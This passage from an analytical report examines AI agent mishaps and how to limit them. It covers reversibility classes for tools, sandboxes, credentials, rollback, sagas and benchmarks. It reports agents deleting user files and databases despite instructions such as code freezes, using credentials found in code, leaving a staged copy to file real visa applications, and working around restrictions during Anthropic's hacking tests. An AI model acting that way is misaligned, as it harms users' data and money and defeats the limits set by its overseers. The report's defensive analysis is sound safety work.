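The agents also had more access than their tasks needed. Renumbering pages doesn't require permission to delete a year of notes, and a routine coding task rarely requires a key that can erase the company's storage. Users often give agents this access without noticing, as Geoffrey Fowler did when his grocery login gave Operator access to his saved credit cards. An agent can also find access that nobody gave it, as happened at PocketOS if Smith is right that the agent found the key in the code. An assessment of what an agent could damage should therefore cover every credential it can read, including those nobody meant it to use.

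According to their users, the agents at Replit and PocketOS and the one that deleted 48,218 files all had an explicit instruction that should have prevented the damage. These reports don't show that such instructions are useless, because nobody writes a news story when an agent obeys a code freeze. But a key that cannot delete storage would have protected PocketOS whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

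Recovery depended on whether the agent could reach the backups. Baude's files survived because Dropbox kept old versions that Claude couldn't delete. At PocketOS, the agent had access to both the database and its backups, and a single mistake removed both. The difference in severity would have been hard to predict from the agents' behaviour, since both destroyed records during tasks that didn't require it. A company can learn more about how bad a deletion would be by testing whether it can restore a backup that the agent's credentials can't delete than by assessing how careful the model is.

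Late discovery made some cases worse. Companies notice an empty database within minutes because customers complain. A false tip in a spam folder affects nobody who might complain, and Anthropic had the record of it for ten weeks before anyone looked. One of the four hacking incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but not the set that contained this incident.

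### Why reports cannot give a failure rate

OpenAI's "handful" of deletions could come from a very reliable agent or a rather unreliable one. If "handful" means five, and one victim in 20 made a report that reached OpenAI, there were about 100 deletions. That would be one in every 10,000 runs if users gave Codex full access in a million runs, but one in a million if they did so in 100 million. OpenAI knows how many runs there were, but it gave no rate, saying only that the deletions happened "extremely rarely".

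The same failures can look common or rare depending on which records somebody searches. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four it already had. That is a rate of about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts came from runs that probably had no chance of causing such an incident. A first scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them, and four cases in that smaller group is a rate of one in 2.3 million. Anthropic's original search of hacking exercises had found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. In those exercises the model had orders to attack something, so it would be a mistake to use that rate for an agent that books flights.

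Anthropic gave no figures for calculating the rate of the less severe actions in its October report. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected.

Losses that make a good story are also more likely to be reported. According to an article collected in the AI Incident Database, Shumer's first post about his files had 4.5 million views. A less prominent user's post about the same loss might get a few hundred. An agent that enters 4 June instead of 3 June in a booking form, or copies one wrong insurance number, usually makes no news. So the reports probably overstate the share of agent failures that involve deletion and understate the share that involve wrong values, which may do more harm in total.

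Who reports damage can also skew the evidence about safeguards. Vaughan found that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion happened with full access and no sandbox, and names three of them. If 80% of heavy users ran Codex that way and the sandbox made no difference, there would still be a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three deletions happened without one. The count alone is therefore weak evidence that the sandbox works. The mechanism is much better evidence, because an agent that cannot write to the home folder cannot delete it, whatever value $HOME has.

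#### Collections of incidents

Public databases collect these cases but don't show how many there are. The AI Incident Database, which human editors maintain, groups a new case with an earlier one if the causes, harms and AI system are the same. If Codex deleted another hundred home folders, the database might therefore gain no new entries. The four reports in its entry on Shumer are articles, some of which also cover Lemos, so their number measures press attention rather than how many people lost files.

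The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) comes from a monitor that uses AI to summarise news coverage. According to its summary, the deletions affected users globally, whereas OpenAI spoke of a handful. Both could be true if the few affected users were in different parts of the world. Because the monitor relies on news coverage, its entries are skewed towards the dramatic losses that journalists prefer to report.

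In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker involved. Cyera sells a product for controlling AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to find many cases. Readers would want to check for duplicates and for cases that rest on a single post before relying on the total. Even if all 188 cases were confirmed, the total would be only a minimum number of failures and wouldn't show how many runs went well.

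#### From a report to a test

A well-documented case is more useful to a tester than one more incident in a count, because she can recreate the conditions and test other agents under them. For the Prisma case, she could put the address of a mock live database in a settings file and ask the agent to compare two versions of the database's structure. For the junction case, she could place a link to a second folder inside a test copy, ask for a clean-up and check whether the second folder survives. She can run both tests without the original model, and they are useful even if the Reddit posts were inaccurate, because the hazard is real.

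Developers could sometimes have written such a test before their own customers lost files. In December 2025, Willison published the Claude Code command that deleted a home folder, seven months before GPT-5.6 deleted Shumer's.

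## Which actions can be undone, and what an error costs

William Baude lost very little when Claude deleted his law notes, because Dropbox had kept earlier versions and he could restore them himself. A reversible action is one whose earlier state the person or agent responsible can restore, with no lasting effect on others. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

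1. A version history or a saved copy holds the earlier state in full.
2. The person responsible can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Baude's deletion met all three conditions. If an agent cancels a traveller's booking by mistake, the airline's log may still hold every detail of the booking, but that meets only the first condition. The traveller can't write the booking back into the airline's database.

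### Restoring, compensating and deleting

When a user can't restore the exact earlier state, they may still be able to compensate by taking a second action that offsets the first, such as getting a refund minus a fee. Deleting the visible result often achieves less, because its effects on other people remain. In each of the five mistakes below, somebody else has already seen the change or acted on it.

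| The agent's mistake | Best remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a file to the wrong person | Compensation, by a correction or apology | The recipient may keep the file |
| Buys a ticket for the wrong day, which the airline refunds | Compensation | Any fee, and any rise in the fare for the right day |
| Publishes a private detail, then deletes the post | Deletion | Readers' memories and copies |
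| Spoils a shared file, which a colleague then edits | Partial restoration | Someone must separate the two sets of changes |
| Pays the wrong person | Compensation, if the recipient agrees | Delay and any fees |

Whether an action can be undone can depend on timing. Some mail services hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses send, and cancelling it then restores the earlier state exactly, because nobody has received it. A minute later, the user can only send a correction. The undo window is the period in which someone can still reverse an action or compensate for it.

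Even a complete record of changes to a shared file may not be enough to undo an error without losing other work. Suppose an agent deletes a paragraph from a contract at ten o'clock, and a colleague rewrites a different paragraph at eleven. Restoring the nine o'clock version brings back the deleted paragraph but erases the colleague's changes.

### When the way back has no price limit

Automated planning, the study of how programs choose sequences of actions, defines reversibility more loosely. According to *POLAR* (2026), an action in classical planning is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. This definition ignores the cost of that sequence, so Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) add a budget in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*. They distinguish the lowest cost of a recovery that might work from the highest possible cost of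 a guaranteed recovery.

Their example is an agent that shops online. Every action costs one unit, except returning an item that has shipped, which costs ten. When the agent tries to add an item to the basket, the item may sell out first. Whether or not it does, the agent can return to its previous state for one unit.

Placing the order is harder to reverse. To get back to a full basket, the agent has to cancel the order, find the item again and add it, which takes three units. If the item has shipped, the agent must return it first, which brings the total to twelve. The item may also sell out before the agent adds it to the basket, forcing another search, and this can happen any number of times. No fixed number of units can therefore guarantee recovery, and Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent get human approval before such an action.

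Whether an action can be undone depends on which earlier state the user wants to restore. A shopper who only wants her money back only has to cancel the order or return the item, which costs ten at most. A traveller with a ticket for the wrong day usually wants a seat on the right day at the original fare, which a refund can't guarantee.

### The undo window for a flight

US law gives air travellers time to undo a reservation. The federal rule (eCFR, *Customer Service Plan*) requires airlines to let customers hold a reservation without paying or cancel it without penalty for at least 24 hours, if they make it a week or more before departure. Airlines can choose which of the two to offer, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*.

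Suppose an agent buys a ticket on 20 May for 4 June instead of 3 June. If the airline offers refunds, the traveller has 24 hours to cancel. The airline doesn't have to move the ticket to 3 June free of charge, so she may have to cancel and buy another at whatever the fare is by then. If the agent had bought the ticket on 30 May, she would have had no federal right to cancel.

The rule also doesn't cover tickets from online travel agencies, although they may offer similar terms. An agent looking for the cheapest fare could save $10 on a third-party site and give up the undo window without telling the user.

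Airlines can also offer more generous refunds than the rule requires and later withdraw them. CBS News' *American Airlines makes its flight refund policy more restrictive* reports that American used to refund tickets cancelled within 24 hours of booking if the flight was at least two days away. On 29 July 2026 it raised that minimum to a week. The change made it riskier to use an agent that books flights three days ahead, even though the agent itself was the same.

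### The expected loss from an action

The cost of an error depends on whether someone catches it in time. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that someone notices within the undo window, u the cost of undoing it, and L the loss otherwise. The expected loss per action is

p[du + (1 − d)L]

Suppose the agent books the wrong date 2% of the time, and a wrong ticket costs the traveller $400 unless she cancels it in time. She catches nine out of ten wrong tickets in time, and cancelling one takes effort she values at $5. The expected loss is 0.02 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 400), or $0.89 per booking. If she couldn't cancel, it would be 0.02 × 400, or $8.

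| Situation | Expected loss per booking |
|---|---|
| No undo window | $8.00 |
| She notices 20% of wrong tickets in time | $6.42 |
| She notices 90% | $0.89 |
| She notices 90%, but the fare for the right day has risen by $40 | $1.61 |
| She notices 99% | $0.18 |

Tickets she doesn't check in time account for $0.80 of the $0.89. Persuading her to read the airline's confirmation email might therefore help a great deal more than making cancellation effortless, which would hardly help. An agent that buys a ticket for 4 June but reports that it is for 3 June does extra harm, because she is less likely to notice the error.

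An undo window can also raise the error rate, because agents may act more readily when the user can reverse the action, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' test. In the booking example, the error rate would have to rise from 2% to 18% to cancel the window's benefit. If the user noticed only 20% of mistakes, a rise to 2.5% would be enough.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASEL* that the expected loss for a whole run is the sum of the expected losses of its actions, even when the errors are correlated. They also simulated ways of deciding which actions to check. One rule chose the check according to how reversible the action was, for instance by trying a reversible change in a sandbox or sending a severe irreversible one to a person. Under this rule, 7.0% of runs still had a seriously harmful error, compared with 15.5% for the same amount of computing when the only available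 check was a second look by software.

These percentages depend heavily on the simulator. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a second look leaves 42% of errors in place, a sandbox 15% and a human reviewer 4%. If real reviewers approve requests without reading them, the advantage could disappear.

### Where the average misleads

Suppose an agent that handles payments has a 1 in 50,000 chance of sending a family's $40,000 house deposit to a stranger, with no way to recover it. The expected loss is $0.80 per payment, slightly less than for the flight booking. As with the rare $1,000 ticket error earlier, the average doesn't show how badly a single mistake could hurt the family.

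One way to account for this is to average the logarithm of the family's wealth instead of the dollars, so that each further dollar lost counts for more. If the family has $50,000, the risk is then as bad as a certain loss of $1.61 per payment. If it has only $40,100, the risk is as bad as a certain loss of $4.81, and this figure grows without limit as the family's wealth approaches $40,000.

Testing can hardly rule out such a risk. By the rule of three, 300 error-free payments are still consistent with an expected loss of $400 per payment. A tester would need about 150,000 error-free payments to show that the error rate was below one in 50,000.

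Some losses also can't be sensibly measured in money. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses the term "goal loss" for a change that makes a user's previously achievable goal unachievable. For example, if a traveller wants to attend her sister's wedding and the agent books a flight for the day after, a refund once the wedding is over doesn't let her attend it.

Planning software can also underestimate such losses. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) analyses planners that score a future partly by its distance from the goal. If an irreversible outcome is scored as if the way back were as short as the way in, it looks only a few steps worse than a safe one, however much time it really loses. The planner may then choose a quick route that risks an irreversible outcome over a slower, safe one.

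### Earlier work on side effects

Reinforcement learning researchers worked on this problem well before agents could do tasks such as booking flights. Waghmare and Sufi cite a 2017 method by Eysenbach and colleagues, in which an agent learns both to do its task and to return to its starting state, so that it can avoid states it couldn't reliably leave.

They also cite Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues' work on relative reachability, from 2018. Their agent pays a penalty for closing off states that it could otherwise have reached:

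penalty = average over all states s of max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

Here x is the agent's current state, and b is the state it would be in if it had done nothing instead of taking its last action. R measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another, from 0 to 1. Breaking a vase adds a large penalty because every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable. Moving the vase adds almost no penalty because the agent can move it back. The penalty grows with the number of states lost, so it is larger for a sweeping irreversible change than for a minor one.

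In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed reversibility-aware learning, which estimates from experience whether actions can be undone. The method trains a neural network to predict which of two moments from a run came first. If the order is easy to predict, as with an intact vase and a broken one, something irreversible has probably happened in between, and the agent can learn to avoid it.

These methods suit agents that can practise in a simulator. An agent with a credit card can't safely make a thousand payments to learn that they are hard to reverse, so its developers have to classify its tools by reversibility in advance.

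### Five classes for 536 tools

With AI assistance, Waghmare and Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore drafted a label for each of 536 tools, choosing from five classes. The tools came from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents. Sufi later reviewed a sample of the labels.

| Class | What it means | Suggested policy | Tools | Labels Sufi agreed with |
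|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| R1, restorable | Meets the three conditions | Act, then tell the user | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known second action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 | 5 of 16 |
| R3, hard to recover | Needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 | 11 of 33 |
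| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall it or compensate for it | Never act alone | 115 | 30 of 34 |

Of the 203 tools that can change something, 57% are in the irreversible class. In Anthropic's sample of real tool calls, however, Claude judged only 0.8% irreversible. The two studies used different criteria, but the gap may also reflect how often agents use each tool. For example, an agent might read a hundred files for every message it sends.

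A tool's class can depend on its inputs. A database tool may read records or erase them, so the classifier applies a lower class when the input matches a narrowly defined safe form. It puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4. The classifier gave the expected class in all 738 checks, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show that it follows its rules but don't test whether those rules are right.

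#### Labels against the tools' own hints

Developers can attach hints to MCP tools, such as whether a tool is read-only, is destructive or deals with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the two. The results differed for 118 tools, or 24.5%. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the hints cannot express compensation, so they could never produce R2.

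The differences between the hints and the draft labels matter most when they change whether the agent asks for approval. An agent following the hints would act without approval on 20 tools whose labels require it, and would ask for approval on 41 tools whose labels don't. Ten tools in the irreversible class had hints describing them as read-only. Without an independent check, nobody can tell whether the hint or the draft label was wrong in each case.

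#### The review

Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools (51%), were more serious for 67, and were less serious for 6. He made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, so his review was not an independent check, as acknowledged in the paper. At least one suggestion was wrong because it didn't account for a browser search tool's ability to write to a file.

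The sample understates agreement across the whole list because it includes every tool in the two smallest classes. Weighted by class size, agreement would be about 74%. Sufi usually accepted the labels at the two extremes, but he moved 30 of the 31 tools labeled restorable to a more serious class. This matters because the suggested policy lets an agent make only restorable (R1) changes without asking, and by his ratings only 2 of the 148 tools were restorable.

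Much of the dispute was about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. If an agent moves a meeting, the calendar may notify everyone invited. The labels depend only on whether the agent can move the meeting back, not on these incidental notifications, so a reviewer who counts the notifications will choose a higher class.

### A rival classification

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) divides actions into four classes. It calls actions that only read "idempotent", and the rest reversible, compensable or irreversible. "Idempotent" is a poor name for the first class, because it normally means that doing an action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Switching off a setting fits that definition, but it still changes the setting. The paper has no separate class for actions that only another person can reverse.

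The two systems classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. A correction is enough to fix a wrong meeting time, but it doesn't help an employee whose salary the agent has sent to the whole company. A single label for "send email" will therefore be too strict for the first email or too lenient for the second.

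Zhai and colleagues argue that improving the model cannot remove the loss from an action that is only compensable, or undo an irreversible one. This follows from their definitions, but it is a useful reminder that a company can reduce the loss from errors by changing the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel an order.

Their attempt to measure a task's flexibility is less convincing. They take the share of available tools that only read data or are fully reversible, and conclude that costly actions will make up at least the remaining share of an agent's actions. By that reasoning, an agent with three harmless tools and one for making payments would take at least 7.5 costly actions on average in a 30-step booking, but a normal booking includes one payment. The conclusion would hold if agents used every tool equally often, but they don't.

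Zhai and colleagues also tested the classes in 1,008 runs where the user changed the request partway through. An agent that went back only as far as the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicted with the new request discarded an average of 0.8 steps per run. An agent that started over discarded 11.4, and the results were about equally good. The tools were simulated, so the test can't show whether a real airline would agree to a cancellation.

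### Did the classes save any approvals?

A finer classification might spare users some interruptions, since an agent could make restorable changes without asking. Waghmare and Sufi checked this by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. The runs came from a successor to τ-bench and from AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey instructions that attackers have hidden in the material the agents read.

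In 1,209 ordinary runs, their gate would have required 1,904 approvals. A simple rule that requires approval before every change would have required 1,895, so the classes would have added nine approvals.

The gate made 1,819 of its requests in customer-service tasks, where the two rules led to requests equally often. Saved copies also helped little, because only 15 of the 59 file additions in the recordings met the conditions for restoring from a copy, and only one of those 15 was in an ordinary run.

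Against attacks, the gate would have paused all 29 harmful actions that Waghmare and Sufi could link to a successful attack, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 extra cases depend on treating a web page request as a possible leak, since an agent can hide data in the address it requests. When the researchers counted these requests as ordinary reading, the gate would have paused 18, the same number as the simple rule. The comparison leaves out another 18 successful attacks that they could not link to a particular action. A replay also can't show what the agent or the user would have done after a pause.

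### Undo commands that destroy other work

Waghmare and Sufi also carried out some of the recoveries they had assumed when labeling actions. In the file tests, they saved a copy of a text file, changed the file, and then tried to undo the change. In some cases, they had a second writer edit the file before the attempt.

| Method | Second writer edited another paragraph | Second writer edited the same line |
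|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved copy | Destroys the later edit | Destroys the later edit |
| Restore only if nobody has touched the file since | Keeps both changes and stops | Keeps both changes and stops |
| Merge the saved copy with the current file | Removes the mistake and keeps the later edit | Keeps both changes and stops |

A proper test has to check that the mistake is gone and that other people's later work is still there. Restoring the saved copy would pass a test that checks only whether the original text is back, even if it erased that work.

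Databases had the same problem. In SQLite, a small database program, the obvious way to undo creating a table is to delete it. This worked if nobody had used the table, but if someone had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table erased that row and left the database looking exactly as it had at the start. The tool for changing records made each change permanent before it returned a result, so SQLite's own rollback command came too late. Writing back saved values worked, provided nobody had changed the same row since.

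Git, the system most programmers use to store versions of their code, failed in a worse way. Its draft label was "restorable", but the standard undo for a commit (a saved set of changes) just moves the history back by one commit. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's mistake in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. During an unfinished merge of two versions, the same command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

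Whether a user could recover an unfinished message after closing a browser tab depended on the browser and the web page. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but in Safari only if the page had saved it. All three browsers lost unsaved text in editors that allow formatting. If a company labeled "close tab" as reversible after testing it in Firefox, the label would be wrong for its Safari users.

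Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to probe particular claims, so the results don't measure how often recovery works in general. They ran most scenarios with only two sample texts, on local files and databases they had made for the tests. The second writer always finished before the undo began, so the tests don't cover changes saved while an undo is still running.

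## Sandboxes, staged changes and rollback

Undoing an agent's mistake can fail or destroy other people's work, so it helps to limit the possible damage before the run. A sandbox limits which files, networks and accounts the agent can reach. With staging, the agent works on a copy, a draft or a branch, and only the last step changes the real system. Rollback records each change so that software can reverse it. All three suit agents that run unattended, because nobody has to approve actions during the run.

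### The sandbox around Codex

OpenAI's coding agent Codex can run commands on a programmer's own computer. OpenAI says that by default Codex has no network access and the operating system confines it, typically to the workspace, the folder it is working in. If the agent ran the clean-up command that deleted most of Matt Shumer's home folder, the operating system would block any deletion outside the workspace, whether or not the model predicted what the command would do.

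Codex's sandbox uses different mechanisms on different operating systems. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes Apple's Seatbelt on a Mac, and Landlock and seccomp on Linux. Landlock controls which files a program can touch, and seccomp blocks the requests a program must make to the operating system to use the network. On Windows, Codex runs commands with restricted permissions. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) lists four modes.

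| Mode | Files the agent can change | Network |
|---|---|---|
| read-only | None | Off |
| workspace-write | The current folder and any the user adds | Off by default |
| external-sandbox | No limit set by Codex | Left to an outer container |
| danger-full-access | Any | On |

The external-sandbox mode is for servers that already run Codex inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. If an agent deletes the home folder, it deletes only the container's, and the server can start a new one.

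A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it. William Baude wanted Claude to edit his course notes, so any sandbox that let it do the job would probably have let it delete them too. The choice of folder therefore matters. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives the company's own settings, which require one of the first two modes but also let Codex write to a general development folder. One bad command could still delete every project in that folder, but not files stored elsewhere, such as the programmer's photos.

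OpenAI lets its own agents reach expected network destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Users can also make particular files unreadable to agents, which OpenAI suggests for files that contain secrets. That might have helped PocketOS, whose agent reportedly found its key in the company's code.

### Credentials and backups

A sandbox on a laptop cannot control a request once it reaches a remote service. The request's effect then depends on the credentials the agent sent, as at PocketOS. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, giving each task only the permissions it needs.

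In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described an early system that applied the principle to agents. The system keeps the user's keys in a vault on her own device and takes out only those a request requires, so an agent that emails a lunch invitation gets the email key but not the bank key. They also suggested giving the model a dummy key, so that it can't disclose the real one.

Deciding which keys a request needs is harder. GoEX searches the request for the name of a service, although developers can substitute a stricter rule. A user who writes "email my landlord, and don't touch my bank account" might therefore unlock the bank key. Patil and colleagues suggest that people could work out the permissions for each action in advance, which is safer but slow. They published a design and working code but no measurements of how much damage the system prevents.

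Agents also often have broader permissions than their task requires. The traveller's agent needs to buy one ticket, but a saved credit card lets it buy anything. A virtual card with a $450 limit would cap her loss, although the agent could still buy a $400 ticket for the wrong day.

The PocketOS deletion showed that backups need their own credentials. It also matters how often a company makes backups and how long it keeps them. If it makes one every 24 hours, a deletion at a random moment loses 12 hours of work on average, and hourly backups reduce that to 30 minutes. If it keeps backups for only 30 days and nobody notices a corrupted record for ten weeks, every remaining backup contains the error.

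### Working on a copy

Programmers commonly have an agent edit a branch, a separate version of the code that they test before merging it into the main one. An email agent can write a draft instead of sending a message. The nearest equivalent for a flight is a hold, which lets the agent reserve a seat before anyone pays for it. Some airlines offer holds under the federal 24-hour rule.

A dry run goes through a command without making the change. Patil and colleagues point out that Amazon's cloud service and Kubernetes, a program that manages software across many servers, already offer dry runs. They want more services to do so and to show the user a preview of the result, arguing that people find it easier to judge an outcome than a proposed action. This seems right for a booking, since a traveller will spot the date more easily on a preview of her ticket than in a line of code.

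If nobody looks at the preview, a dry run catches only commands that would fail. A dry run of a booking for 4 June succeeds even if the user wanted a different date, because the booking is technically valid. The real system can also change between the dry run and the purchase, for instance if someone else buys the last seat.

GoEX also uses copies to test whether an action can be undone. It duplicates a folder inside a container, performs the action there, runs the proposed reversal and compares the result with the original. Copying a whole database would take too many resources, so a language model writes a small stand-in with the same structure. The model also writes the action, the reversal and the test, so the same mistake could affect all three and the test would still pass.

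Staging fails if the copy is linked to the original, as it apparently was to the live project when Claude Code deleted 48,218 files. It also fails if the agent can leave the copy, as Anthropic's agents did when they filed real visa applications. A network rule that allowed only the imitation site would have stopped those agents with an error message.

### Snapshot, act, check, commit or restore

Rollback can be written as a short procedure.

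1. Save the current state of everything the agent might change.
2. Let the agent carry out a limited number of actions.
3. Check whether the result is acceptable.
4. If it is, keep the changes. Otherwise, restore the saved state, and perhaps try again.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services this way. The check in step 3 is a severity score:

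severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. STRATUS runs at most 20 commands, then keeps the changes if the score is no higher than before and undoes them otherwise.

Whenever the repair agent changes an object, STRATUS saves the object's earlier state on a stack. A separate undo agent can then restore these states from newest to oldest. It follows the stack mechanically, so it can't make a bad choice. STRATUS refuses irreversible commands or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

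Chen and colleagues prove that no attempt can leave the score higher than it was at the start. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. Each attempt then either ends with a score no higher than before or returns to where it began. The second assumption is harder to meet, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains a challenge when a change involves outside systems or application-specific data.

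The guarantee also doesn't cover the time during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software update raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before STRATUS brings it back to 15. Customers would have had worse service in the meantime. The score also misses damage that sets off no alarm. If a repair corrupts an archive that nobody is reading, the score may not change, in which case STRATUS keeps the corrupted version.

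The researchers tested how much undoing contributes by removing it. They used 13 repair problems and GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undoing | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undoing | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying from a half-broken system hardly helped and took longer than undoing first. But thirteen problems is a small sample. If undoing made no difference, a gap as wide as nine against three would still occur in about 5% of such comparisons.

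STRATUS also solved half of the 18 problems on a second benchmark, but that result is less convincing. In eight of the problems, it took advantage of an artificial feature of the test: restarting the affected programs removed the planted faults. Chen and colleagues say restarting may not fix real faults.

#### What a weak check lets through

When failed attempts can be undone, the user needs only one good attempt, so the effective success rate is close to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 15% of independent attempts has an 80% chance of at least one success in ten. This is useful only if the check can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

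Suppose the check accepts every good attempt and 10% of the bad ones, and the agent stops at the first attempt it accepts. Each attempt then has a 15% chance of ending the run with a good result and an 8.5% chance of ending it with a bad one. If the agent can make up to ten attempts, the user gets a good result 59% of the time, a bad result that passed the check 34% of the time, and no result 7% of the time. Compared with a single attempt, allowing ten makes both good results and undetected failures about four times as common.

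### Cancelling a trip in reverse

A traveller can't undo a booking by restoring the airline's database to an earlier state. For jobs that involve several independent parties, agent developers have borrowed the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987 for long database operations. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) explains that a saga divides the job into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately and has a compensating step, C₁ to Cₙ. If step j fails, the software runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁.

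Suppose an agent has to book a flight, a hotel and a car.

1. It books the flight and records the confirmation number and the $100 cancellation fee.
2. It books the hotel and records the $20 cancellation fee.
3. It tries to book a car, but there are none left.
4. It cancels the hotel, then the flight.

The traveller has no bookings and has lost $120. Cancelling in reverse order matters when a later booking depends on an earlier one, such as a hotel room at a rate available only to people with a flight. The agent could cancel three unrelated bookings in any order.

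The order of booking matters more. Suppose each booking has a 10% chance of failing and the car can be cancelled free. If the agent books the flight, then the hotel, then the car, the expected cost of cancellations is

0.9 × 0.1 × $100 + 0.9² × 0.1 × $120 = $18.72

If it books the car, then the hotel, then the flight, the only fee it risks is the hotel's, and the expected cost is 0.9² × 0.1 × $20, or $1.62. In general, if p is the chance that a booking fails, the cheapest order goes from the lowest to the highest value of

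cancellation fee × (1 − p)/p

So if the flight had an even chance of being sold out, the agent should book it after the car but before the hotel. This doesn't account for the possibility that the fare rises while the agent is booking the car.

#### Cancelling only what has to go

A traveller who can't rent a car may prefer a taxi to losing the whole trip. SagaLLM therefore records which bookings depend on which, cancels only those affected and replans that part. Zhai and colleagues' agent instead reverses everything from the first conflicting action onward. If the traveller changes her mind about the hotel after all three bookings are made, the agent cancels the car too, even if it still suits her. Zhai and colleagues prove that their stopping point is the cheapest, but only among rollbacks to a single point in the sequence, so a rollback that keeps the car could be cheaper.

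Chang and Geng use a trip to Berlin and Cologne to explain SagaLLM, but they tested it on scheduling puzzles about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding. In one puzzle, a traffic alert arrives at 1:00 p.m., after a guest called Pat has driven to the airport and picked up two friends. DeepSeek R1 made a new schedule in which Pat leaves for the airport at 1:05. An agent could lose track of a hotel booking in the same way, so a saga needs a log of completed steps that the model can't rewrite.

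The tests support keeping such a log, but they provide little evidence about cancellation. No agent had to obtain a refund, and Chang and Geng report individual cases without a success rate. They state that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but they also report that OpenAI's o1 produced a workable schedule that got everyone to the wedding in time for the photographs. Their complaint is that it was too cautious.

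Other people can see a saga's intermediate steps, which a private snapshot would hide. Another guest may find the hotel full because of a room the agent is about to release. A cancellation can also fail, leaving the traveller with only part of the trip booked.

### When the confirmation gets lost

Suppose the hotel takes the payment but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the room is booked. If it tries again, it may book a second room, and if it gives up, the traveller may pay for a room she doesn't know about.

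*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem in 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. Each agent did each task twice under the same starting conditions, once normally and once with the confirmation lost after the change had gone through. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost and the harness simply repeated the call, they recovered correctly in only 42.8% of the cases where the normal run had succeeded. The change happened more than once in 53.3% of all runs with a lost confirmation.

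The usual remedy for duplicate requests is an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. With keys, correct recovery rose from 65% to 100% on the wire transfer and from 40% to 100% on the subscription. But only three of the 12 simulated services recognised the keys, so duplicates fell only to 45.4% overall.

Sah and colleagues then ran the tasks with two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. With simple retrying, these models recovered in 21.5% of cases, about half the Llama models' rate, and produced duplicates in 58.4% of runs. They recovered in 33.2% of cases when three of the 12 services recognised the keys, and in 97.2%, with no duplicates, when all 12 did. Changing the services therefore made far more difference than changing the model, but the person who runs the agent usually can't change the services. Twelve tasks are also too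 few to predict how often this would happen elsewhere, even with many runs of each.

The right response depends on when the fault occurs. If the connection failed before anything changed, retrying was safe, and the newer models recovered about 78% of the time. If the fault struck halfway through a change, neither retrying nor keys ever worked on the four tasks tested. Checking the system's state before retrying rescued 25.9% of cases, all from one task. Restoring a snapshot could in principle repair a half-finished change, but Sah and colleagues left it out of the main comparison, partly because nobody outside a payment company can take a snapshot of its system.

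### A restored agent that pays twice

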